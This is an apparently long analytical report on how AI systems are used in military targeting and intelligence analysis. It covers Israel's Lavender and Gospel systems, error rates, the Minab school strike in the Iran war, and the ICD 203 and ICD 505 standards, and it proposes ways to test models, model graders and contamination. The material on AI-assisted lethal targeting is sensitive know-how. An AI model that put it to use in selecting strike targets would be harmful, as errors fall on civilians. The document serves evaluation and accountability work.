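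Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, about 730 times as many. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. The military says that the Gospel also reduced civilian casualties, but it has not published the figures needed to verify this.

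### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian in writing that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of people approved for attack. It said it uses no AI that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

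The IDF's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the lecture by the unit's AI chief, who said of the tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Its denial about procedure is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Logs of which files each analyst opened, and for how long, would settle whether analysts followed those directives, but the IDF has not released any.

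The Post's reporting supports parts of the +972 account and complicates others. Two people said that at the start of the war the army cut the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any such intelligence, and another person said that at times the only corroboration was that the target was male. But the Post reports that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work, so it is not an average for the whole army.

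The +972 sources also disagree about dates, perhaps because they served in different units. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. Others said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and the full list entered the tracking systems a few weeks later. Readers also cannot tell whether any officer spoke to both news organisations, which would make the two investigations less independent than they appear. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

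### The language models around the target lists

Language tools affect targeting in Gaza less visibly, by producing text that other systems and people treat as evidence. In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) found from internal company data that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the October 2023 attack. An intelligence officer told them the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. He searches the text for useful passages, such as one person giving another directions, and staff can check these against the military's in-house targeting systems.

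Errors can enter at each of these steps. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech-transcription model, can insert words that no one said, although the data did not show which OpenAI models the military used. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. Microsoft later confirmed on its website that it had supplied AI services, including translation. It did not explain how the military used them and declined to answer written questions from the Associated Press.

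Unit 8200 has also built its own large language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* cites three security sources who confirmed the project. One source said the training text contained 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by intercepting Palestinians' conversations. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the sources did not make clear whether the army had deployed it. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* comes from the same joint investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

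The evidence that the unit uses smaller language models is firmer. Sources told +972 that these models translate conversations into Hebrew and pick out Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Commanders in the West Bank can read the translations without knowing Arabic and choose people to arrest. But a commander who reads only the Hebrew cannot notice a mistranslation. The Post reports that an internal audit found Arabic-processing systems that missed key slang, and that Unit 8200 was meanwhile cutting its Arabic specialists, who were best placed to catch such mistakes.

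Reports to senior commanders also did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones, according to the Post. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, adding that the person preparing a report might not have known the difference either. Individual analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders could not trace the findings they received in this way.

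### What a 10% error rate can mean

The 10% figure comes from a check done before the army approved Lavender's lists. According to +972's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army has not published the sample, the definition of an error or the evidence the checkers used.

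The figure describes the people Lavender marked. The share of them it marked correctly is called its precision. At 90% precision, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 mistakes. The figure cannot mean that Lavender marked 10% of Gaza's civilians, because that would be well over 200,000 people. The 3,700 mistakes would be about 0.16% of everyone in Gaza who was not a militant, which is the false-positive rate. The same list could therefore accurately be described as "10% wrong" or as "wrong about fewer than one civilian in 600". Neither number measures how many militants the program missed, because the staff sampled only people it had selected.

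Sampling error adds uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 names and found, hypothetically, that 270 were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people on the full list. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not fix the more serious problems.

One of these is that the threshold moved. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. People with lower ratings resemble known militants less, so the added names are likely to include a larger share of mistakes. Suppose that a strict threshold gives 10,000 names, of which 10% are wrong, and that lowering it adds another 10,000, of which 40% are wrong. The error rate for the whole list is then 25%, and the original check says nothing about the change. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the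 next three paragraphs.)

The definition of a correct answer was also loose. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. One source who worked with the data scientists said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally broad definition, they would have counted such people as correct. If 45 of the 270 "correct" names in the sample belonged to police officers or rescue workers with no military role, only 225 of the 300 would be members of the armed wing, and the error rate would be 25%. B. described the 10% as people who were not in the armed wing at all, which is a different measure from the one the check reportedly used.

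The measured error rate also depends on the ground truth the checkers used. They presumably worked from intelligence files, and Lavender drew on intelligence data too. If 60 of the 300 names are wrong, but half of those mistakes come from phone records the checkers also trust, they will find 30 mistakes and report an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%. They could also overstate the rate if they counted every name they could not confirm as a mistake. The IDF has described the aim of the Gospel as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification, but the two will also match when both rely on the same bad record.

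A strike depends on naming the right person, linking that person to the right phone, and placing them in a particular building at a particular time. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man; checking for a male voice would not catch these mistakes.

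Some officers defended the approach. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant, so the army must accept some errors. To assess B.'s argument, an evaluator would need the error rate of people doing the same task without the software, ideally on the same names, and nobody has published one. The Post's sources did describe an audit in which a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been, but that was a different tool.

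Civilian harm could be high even with a low error rate. Two of +972's sources said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The IDF disputes this and says it assesses every strike individually. Deaths within such a limit would not count as errors in a check of whether the names were right.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven supported the campaign and was using Claude as its language model when the strikes began. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration said it had used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran, while defending one of his data centres in a federal lawsuit.

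The number of strikes per day is an imperfect guide to how long staff spent reviewing each target. Planners can prepare deliberate targets months or years before a war, so 1,000 strikes in a day do not show that staff reviewed 1,000 targets that day. Planners may have had less time to prepare the later strikes, even though the pace had slowed to roughly 400 a day. For targets prepared long in advance, the greater danger is that conditions at the target change between the review and the strike.

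Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely performed as programmed but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

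### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. O'Connor gives a toll of about 120 children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, gives 168 civilians. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a CNN report and gives a toll of more than 170 people. The figures may differ partly because O'Connor's covers only children.

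Press accounts describe the cause as an outdated entry in a target database. A wall built years earlier separated the school from a neighbouring military compound, and publicly available information indicated that the building was a school. If those accounts are right, the evidence needed to correct the entry was available. An analyst could have found the wall by comparing old and new satellite images and identified the school by searching public sources. But someone had to recheck the entry, and old entries look the same as new ones on a map unless the software displays their age.

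Accounts differ on whether the old record fully explains the strike. Defense One's analysis emphasised the role of human-maintained data and argued that Claude does not recommend targets. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Other press reports, which O'Connor says cite US officials, blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence.

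These explanations can all be true at once, though each would leave different evidence. An old record can produce the error, a warning can go unanswered, and a reviewer can accept the result because it came from a system that is usually right.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Outdated record | An old date of last observation and no later check of the building |
| Ignored warning | A dated message or database note that questioned the target, with no action after it |
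| Over-reliance on AI | Logs in which reviewers approved the system's output without opening the underlying record |
| Software fault | A newer record in the system that the software failed to retrieve or display |

The Pentagon has not published any of this evidence. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the results on 13 July. Days later, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review for months. That review may matter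 more to an evaluator than the main findings, because it should show how the record went out of date and who could have noticed. The Pentagon had still not released any findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

### What a test has to reproduce

An evaluation should first consider the age of the data, because a model can summarise an old record perfectly and still mislead its reader. Suppose that 1% of buildings in a database change function each year (an invented rate) and nobody updates their entries. After ten years, a list of 1,000 such buildings contains about 96 wrong entries before any model processes it. A test should therefore include files that pair an old entry with a newer image or public source that contradicts it. The evaluator checks whether the output gives the date of the last observation rather than the date of the last edit, and whether the user asks for a new observation.

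Reviewers in a test should have the same amount of time as they would in practice. The IDF's directives require an independent examination, but officers reported reviews lasting anywhere from 20 seconds to five hours, and a system that is safe with five hours of review may be dangerous with 20 seconds. An evaluator can give comparable groups of reviewers the same files with different time limits and record which documents they open. If reviewers with an hour open no more documents than those with three minutes, the extra time isn't providing an extra check.

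Reviewers who do well on ten files in a quiet room may do worse on the hundredth file of a shift, with a superior asking for more, so the test should run at the expected workload. Whenever officers lower the threshold for inclusion, the evaluator should measure precision again using a sample of only the newly added names. Combining these names with the original ones would hide a high error rate among the people whom the change put at risk.

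Errors that the model and the reviewer share are the hardest to detect. Suppose, again using invented rates, that 10% of a model's nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes they can detect. If they can detect all of them, 2% of the original nominations remain as uncaught mistakes. If half of the mistakes come from a record that the reviewers also trust, they catch 80% of the other half and 6% remain, three times as many. To measure how often reviewers miss shared errors, an evaluator should place some seeded errors in the model's summary and others in the database it draws on, and establish the right answer from a source that neither the model nor the reviewers used. Reviewers who catch only the errors in the summary are checking only the model's reading of the record, and they would have approved the building at Minab.

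## Turning analytic standards into test criteria

An evaluator needs a definition of failure before counting a model's failures. For written analysis, US intelligence agencies already have one in ICD 203, and reviewers were grading reports against it long before analysts had language models.

### Where ICD 203 came from

US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their joint estimate of October 2002 misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which called for reports to describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly and separate reporting from analysts' assumptions. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007 and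 revised it in 2015. According to the government's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) retells an episode from before the Iraq war. A source known as Curve Ball was arguably the most important for the claim that Iraq had a mobile biological weapons programme. The only US intelligence official who had met him told the CIA of doubts about his credibility. A senior officer on the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war was "going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", but added that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". ICD 203 now requires that kind of warning. Critics of the directive blame policymakers more than analysts for both failures, and rules about how to write reports cannot make readers heed them.

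ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets five broad standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards. Each agency must also run a regular programme to grade its reports against these standards, so an evaluator can use the existing grading procedure as well as the standards.

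### Nine standards as nine tests

The table applies the nine tradecraft standards to the invented warehouse report, which contains a second-hand claim that the warehouse held rockets until last autumn and that traders have used it since. The failing outputs are also invented.

| Standard | Observable test | Scorer | Failing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources | The text gives how the source knew, when the event took place and any reason for doubt | Software for missing details, expert for content | "A reliable source reports rockets in the warehouse." |
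| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | Each main judgement has a likelihood term from the directive's scale and the reasons for it | Software for the term, expert for the reasons | "We have high confidence that the group very likely stores rockets there." |
| 3. Separate information, assumptions and judgements | A reader can label each sentence as reported, assumed or concluded, and the labels match the sources | Expert | "The group stores rockets in the warehouse." |
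| 4. Analyse alternatives | The text gives a plausible rival explanation and the evidence that would favour it | Expert | "Alternatively, the group may store mortars there." |
| 5. Show relevance and implications | The text answers the reader's question and explains what follows from the answer | Expert or intended reader | Asked who uses the building now, the model gives a history of the group's rockets |
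| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The conclusion follows from the evidence, and the text deals with contrary evidence | Expert | "Traders rent the warehouse. It is therefore an active weapons store." |
| 7. Explain change or consistency | The text compares the judgement with earlier assessments and explains any difference | Expert with the earlier assessments | "This is consistent with previous analysis," when last year's assessment called the building empty |
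| 8. Make accurate judgements | The judgement is specific enough to check, and it later proves true | Expert for clarity, outcome records for truth | "Militant activity near the market could continue." |
| 9. Use visuals effectively | The map or chart shows the same facts, dates and doubts as the text | Expert | A solid red "weapons store" icon with today's date |

Software can check more of standard 2 than of any other standard. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence concerns the basis for a judgement and likelihood concerns the event. A short script can find sentences that break this rule, as well as missing dates and citations, but it can't determine whether "very likely" should have been "roughly even chance".

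Some automated scores count the words that a summary shares with a reference text. These scores suit intelligence work poorly, because dropping "until last autumn" removes only three words but reverses what the report implies about the present. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that CyberThreat-Eval, a test built on the workflow of cyber-threat analysts, replaces such scores with analysts' judgements. The models tested included older, GPT-4-class systems. By the analysts' criteria, they sorted relevant articles from irrelevant ones adequately, but none drafted an acceptable report when it was hard to establish who was behind an attack.

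An expert has to judge whether a model meets standards 3 to 6, but can work from fairly specific requirements. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, offers some for standards 3 and 4. Suppose a surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A model should report those facts. If it calls the driving "evasive", it should mark that as a characterisation and cite a source on what evasive driving looks like. The evaluator then adds a second report showing that someone else was driving, and checks whether the model revises its findings. McMahon, a serving intelligence analyst, proposes these requirements as the basis for an experiment but gives no results.

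Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing, asks how to verify that a model complies with ICD 203. For some of the standards, an evaluator needs more than the model's output. Checking standard 7 requires the earlier assessments, and checking whether a judgement was true under standard 8 requires the outcome. The broad standards also require more information. To check whether a draft used all available sources, an evaluator has to know what else was in the document store, and political bias may appear only when the evaluator compares drafts written for readers with different preferences.

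### What ICD 505 adds for AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as ICD 505, governs AI across the intelligence agencies. People remain "responsible and accountable" for the analysis and decisions they base on AI. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent this. Staff must be able to review and challenge AI findings and, when appropriate, reject or replace them. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, the directive on sourcing. A system that drafts a report but hides the underlying documents would therefore fall short of ICD 505, even if the report looked fine to a reviewer.

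An evaluator can turn these duties into tests. In the warehouse example, the evaluator can check whether the AI label stays attached when other software copies the model's summary into a database and then into a ranked list. Senior Israeli commanders reportedly received findings with no such label. The evaluator can also have an analyst reject the database entry "Status: active" and check whether the building's place in the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the analyst can reject the output on screen but can't stop other people from relying on it.

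Parts of the directive leave thresholds to the evaluator. An analyst who rewrites a model's draft in her own words has arguably still produced something that AI "substantially influenced". Agencies must maintain traceability only "to the maximum extent practicable". They can waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver within three days. They must keep testing for unexpected changes in performance, but they choose how often. The directive doesn't cover tests of a commercial product before purchase, and neither directive automatically applies to a military staff outside the intelligence community. Evaluators in those settings would have to write the requirements into their own test plans.

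### How far human graders agree

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) measured how often experts applying ICD 203 give the same report different grades. They recruited 15 people with experience of marking university essays, trained them for two hours and had each of them grade the same 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The graders used a lightly edited version of the rubric that ODNI's own reviewers use, without the standard on changes in judgement.

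Their measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from differences between raters or from chance. For a single rater it was 0.366, which counts as poor.

Averaging scores from several raters improves reliability because one rater's severity partly cancels another's leniency. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability of about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured 0.608 and 0.897. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, although the 95% interval for three ran from 0.416 to 0.800. Removing the criterion on visuals raised the reliability of three raters to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. To compare two models,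 an evaluator should therefore have the same panel grade both sets of reports without knowing which model wrote which. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the graders rather than the models.

The raters were not intelligence officers, and each problem came with all the information needed to solve it. Experienced reviewers might agree more often, but real reports are harder to grade.

The raters' complaints are especially relevant to language models. One felt that the rubric "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", which a model can do easily whether or not the analysis is sound. The rubric's accuracy criterion is also misleading. It grades judgements as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", so a clear, confident and false statement could get the top mark.

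Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that the standards lead to correct judgements. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out that the case for ICD 203 rests on three assumptions: different people can apply it consistently, it captures good reasoning, and good reasoning produces more accurate judgements. Their two experiments gave some support to the first two when the raters were trained, but did not test the third, so a model that scores well on the rubric still needs a separate test of how often its judgements are correct.

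### Language models as graders

Having three experts read every output is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a second language model as the grader. Analysts may soon depend on model graders in their daily work too. Defense One reported that the CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to military staff work. Models read a packet of ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and write the brief that defines the problem for military planners. A grading model then checks the brief against expert-written pass/fail items, 1,257 in total across ten scenarios. To test the grader, four trained planners independently marked 190 items. The grader agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of the 164 items where there was one.

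Some of that agreement is due to chance. The planners' majority failed 66% of the items and the grader failed 57%, so two graders marking at random with those rates would agree about 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, which here is (0.78 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.54. The planners agreed with one another less, at 0.42 on a related measure, and adding the grader as a fifth member left the panel's agreement almost unchanged. The grader was about as good as another planner, on a task where planners often disagree.

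Results in law are similar. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model grader agreed with legal experts on 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59. But in *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the grader met the study's standard for replacing an expert only on answers written by people. It failed on answers written by models, which are what an evaluator of language models has to grade.

Model graders tend to favour polished answers, which is one reason to use them with caution. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly favoured the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. Three models preferred longer answers and one preferred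 shorter ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so an evaluator should repeat the test on the grader in use.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) report in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that leading models gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a business pitch for private school tutoring in China, which the country had banned in 2021. The models praised the pitch's confident projections. When the researchers made the models write down relevant background knowledge before grading, the score Claude gave fell from 9.3 to 6.5, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9. Model graders could give the same praise to an intelligence report that misses one decisive fact.

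Agreement among several model graders is weak evidence that their grades are correct, because they can make the same errors. Across 32 models, Song and colleagues found that three graders ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed much less about individual texts (0.72). Such graders may be good enough to choose between two models but not to judge whether a particular report is sound. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that majority votes among graders help, with diminishing returns. Agreement with human graders also depends on the type of question. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on the quality of answers to cultural questions, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics.

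Test designers can address this by giving the grader narrow questions. A grader asked "Does the draft analyse alternatives?" may reward a draft just for having a heading on alternatives, whereas "Does the draft mention that traders may now rent the building?" has a checkable answer. Experts have to write such questions in advance because omissions are the main problem, and a grader that sees only the draft cannot notice what is missing without a list of what to look for. In *MA-Bench*, at least 60% of the failures on required content were outright omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. One packet named seven partner governments, but the model's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners".

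The wording of the items also affects agreement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found much weaker agreement on items about serious mistakes, with a kappa of 0.21. They traced the drop to the wording, because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present. This confused the human graders as well. An evaluator should define "pass" as good work throughout and strip the formatting before grading. The evaluator should also check the grader's marks against those of at least three experts, using a sample that includes drafts with known faults.

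### Whether the standards need changing

McMahon argues that ICD 203 should state who owns the analysis. Once a model has suggested a conclusion, it may be hard to separate from the analyst's own thinking, and he cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. He would add a rule that analysts rely on "their own, independent judgment" and can explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ICD 505, issued after his paper, makes people accountable but doesn't require them to be able to explain the reasoning. An evaluator can test this ability by taking away the draft and asking the analyst to defend its main judgement.

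In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) calls generative AI a "co-author of analytic reasoning" because it influences how analysts frame a problem before they begin to weigh evidence. She thinks current policy and tradecraft don't resolve basic questions such as how to audit that influence or stop analysts from losing their skills. She recommends that reports describe the prompts and separate AI contributions from human ones, that analysts use several models, and that agencies review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. Her argument is plausible, but she offers no measurements of how often AI changes an analyst's framing or whether it makes the framing worse.

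The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion piece, also recommends recording prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It warns that high-quality graphics can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, a problem that standard 9 barely addresses. In an older criticism unrelated to AI, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that tradecraft norms grew out of the views of respected insiders and that nobody has systematically tested whether they work. If they are right, adding AI clauses to ICD 203 would extend standards that have not been shown to work.

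The counterargument is that the existing standards are enough if agencies enforce them. A report that hides a weak source breaks standard 1 whether a person or a model wrote it. McMahon concedes that the duty to describe "methodologies" is broad enough to cover AI, and that the duty of objectivity can extend to a tool's influence. Before analysts had these tools, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman concluded that ICD 203 could improve intelligence products if "properly applied". ICD 505 largely follows this approach, since it requires AI systems to support the existing standards and leaves analytic bias to ICD 203.

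The reply is mostly right about grading a finished text, because none of the nine tests in the table depends on who wrote the text. The reply is weaker on how the text was produced. McMahon notes that an analyst may not know that AI produced a finding she relies on, in which case she can't disclose it, however strictly her agency enforces standard 1. Agencies therefore need logs of prompts, model versions and edits, which they could require without rewriting the nine standards.

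Britain's Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war, as Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman summarise it, recommended that analysts describe the strength of their evidence, be explicit about likelihood and keep facts apart from judgement. These recommendations closely match the first three American standards. The inquiry also warned against sliding from supposition to certainty through "constant repetition of received wisdom". The nine American standards have no separate item for this, but it should be tested separately in language models because they can make one report look like several, as happened with the warehouse.

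### Choosing what to test

An evaluator can apply the same criteria to the model alone, the full software system or the human-machine team. *MA-Bench* grades a brief the same way however it was produced, so its items could be used to test all three. But its published results cover only models given every document in the prompt, and it has no human-written briefs for comparison. CyberThreat-Eval also tested only the model.

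Testing the model alone takes little time or money, so it suits a first comparison each time a supplier releases a new version. It can show whether the model fails to separate fact from judgement or often drops caveats. Checking whether the draft drew on all available sources, or whether the AI label remains, requires testing at least the full system, which adds the search program, the database and the screen. Only a test of the team can show whether analysts use their power to reject the output and can explain the judgements they sign.

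Results can differ widely between the model alone, the full system and the finished product. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model mentions a contrary report 95% of the time when the evaluator puts it in the prompt. In the full system, the search program finds that report only 70% of the time, so only about 67% of drafts mention it. Analysts fix a fifth of the omissions, which raises the share to about 73% in finished products. The evaluator also needs a comparison group of analysts who do the same work without the model. If they mention the contrary report 80% of the time, the tool has made the finished product worse on this measure.

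## Building test cases with known answers

Evaluators cannot score a judgement until they know the truth, and in intelligence work they often learn it years after the model has left service, or never. The adversary may keep it secret, and a strike on the warehouse in the earlier example could destroy the evidence of what was inside. Evaluators therefore have to find or build cases whose answers they already know or will soon learn.

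Each case needs two answers, one for what was true and one for what the reports supported, because these can differ. Suppose the group had moved rockets back into the warehouse last week without the reports showing it. Calling the building an active weapons store would be right by luck, whereas requesting a new observation would be the correct response to the evidence. Evaluators should grade individual cases on what the reports supported and use the true outcomes to assess large numbers of cases together. In some cases, the right answer should be that the reports don't contain enough evidence to tell. Otherwise, a model could get full marks without ever giving that answer.

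### Four sources of ground truth

Closed historical cases contain real reporting, including its gaps, contradictions and bad translations. Preparing them takes a lot of work because someone has to reconstruct what analysts had on a given date, remove everything added later and often get documents declassified. The model's training data also typically includes the outcome. For example, a current model tested on the 2002 reports of an Iraqi mobile biological weapons programme was almost certainly trained on texts saying that investigators never found one. Case files that never became public largely avoid this problem, but only cleared staff can use them. Closed cases are also an unusual sample, because agencies tend to establish the truth about cases that somebody investigated, often after something went wrong.

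Questions about the near future avoid contamination completely. An evaluator might ask whether a satellite image taken next Friday will show trucks outside a particular warehouse. Such questions are easy to write, but someone has to collect the answers, and the evaluator has to wait for them while suppliers release new models. The questions also typically favour visible, short-lived events, such as trucks parking outside a building, which provide little evidence of what is inside it.

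To create simulated reporting, the author first decides the facts, then works out what each source or sensor could have noticed and writes the reports to match, including mistakes. The author knows the exact answer and can change one detail at a time, such as the date the rockets left. Good cases take a lot of expert time, and a second expert should try to solve each one to confirm that the reports support the intended answer. Cases tend to be too tidy, with every clue the solution needs and too little irrelevant material. When a language model writes the reports, the text can also sound unnatural. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used model-written social media posts for one of its tests and reports that they contained redundant, artificial phrasing.

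The organisers of a military exercise know where every unit is because they placed it there or fitted it with a tracker. The reports come from real sensors and tired people, so evaluators can test the whole human-machine team. Exercises cost the most, and each one yields only a few separate cases. Their typical flaw is that colleagues with familiar equipment play the enemy and the script leaves things out. For example, the Vincennes crew's exercise in the Philippines let them rely on a transponder mode that airliners don't have.

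Simulated cases are the most practical way to test every new model version. Evaluators can then use closed files and exercises to check whether the results hold on real material.

### Has the model already read the answer?

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the answers to a test, or text that gives them away. Anthropic's targeting study includes a simple check for it. In one of the study's tests, models had to use a week of posts by 1,697 Twitter users to work out where each user lived. The posts came from GeoText, a collection that has been public since 2010 and replaces all usernames with codes. To find out whether the models had memorised the collection, Anthropic gave them only the codes of 185 held-out users and asked where those users lived.

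None of the models did better than a program that always guesses New York City, which had a median error of 677 km on these users. The models' median errors were 800 to 2,000 km. With the posts and a search tool, the best model had a median error of 20 km. A monitor blocked any search that contained a code or copied a stretch of a post, so the models couldn't look up the collection.

The probe makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the whole list, but it could miss two kinds of recall. A model might remember a location from a distinctive sentence but not from a meaningless code. It might also have memorised a small share of the users, such as a tenth, which would barely change its median error. An evaluator who copies the probe should therefore also count exact hits, and add a version that contains only posts too bland to reveal a location.

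Anthropic checked a separate test on photographs more directly, by repeating it with images from after the models' training cutoff, the date their training data ends. The results had a similar distribution.

Another common check is to give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) finds that such checks err in both directions, because a model can guess a predictable ending it has never seen and can fail to reproduce text it learned from. Checks that use a model's word probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data do little better than chance under controlled conditions. A sensible precaution is to run the same check on similar texts written after the cutoff, which shows how often it raises a false alarm.

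A lower score on events after a model's cutoff than on events before it does not by itself prove that the model memorised answers, although many evaluators treat it as a sign of this. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read an answer. Four of the five still did better on questions that resolved sooner after the cutoff, because models know more about the background to those events.

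They propose two better checks. The first is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the model's training cutoff, which points to contamination because memorised answers stop at that date, whereas background knowledge fades gradually. The second is to compare the model with a control model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tested model scores 12 points lower on the newer questions than on the older ones, and the control model scores 5 points lower. The 7-point difference estimates how much memorisation inflated the tested model's score on the older questions. This works only if the two models' background knowledge fades at a similar rate, and a control that is too weak will make the inflation look larger than it is.

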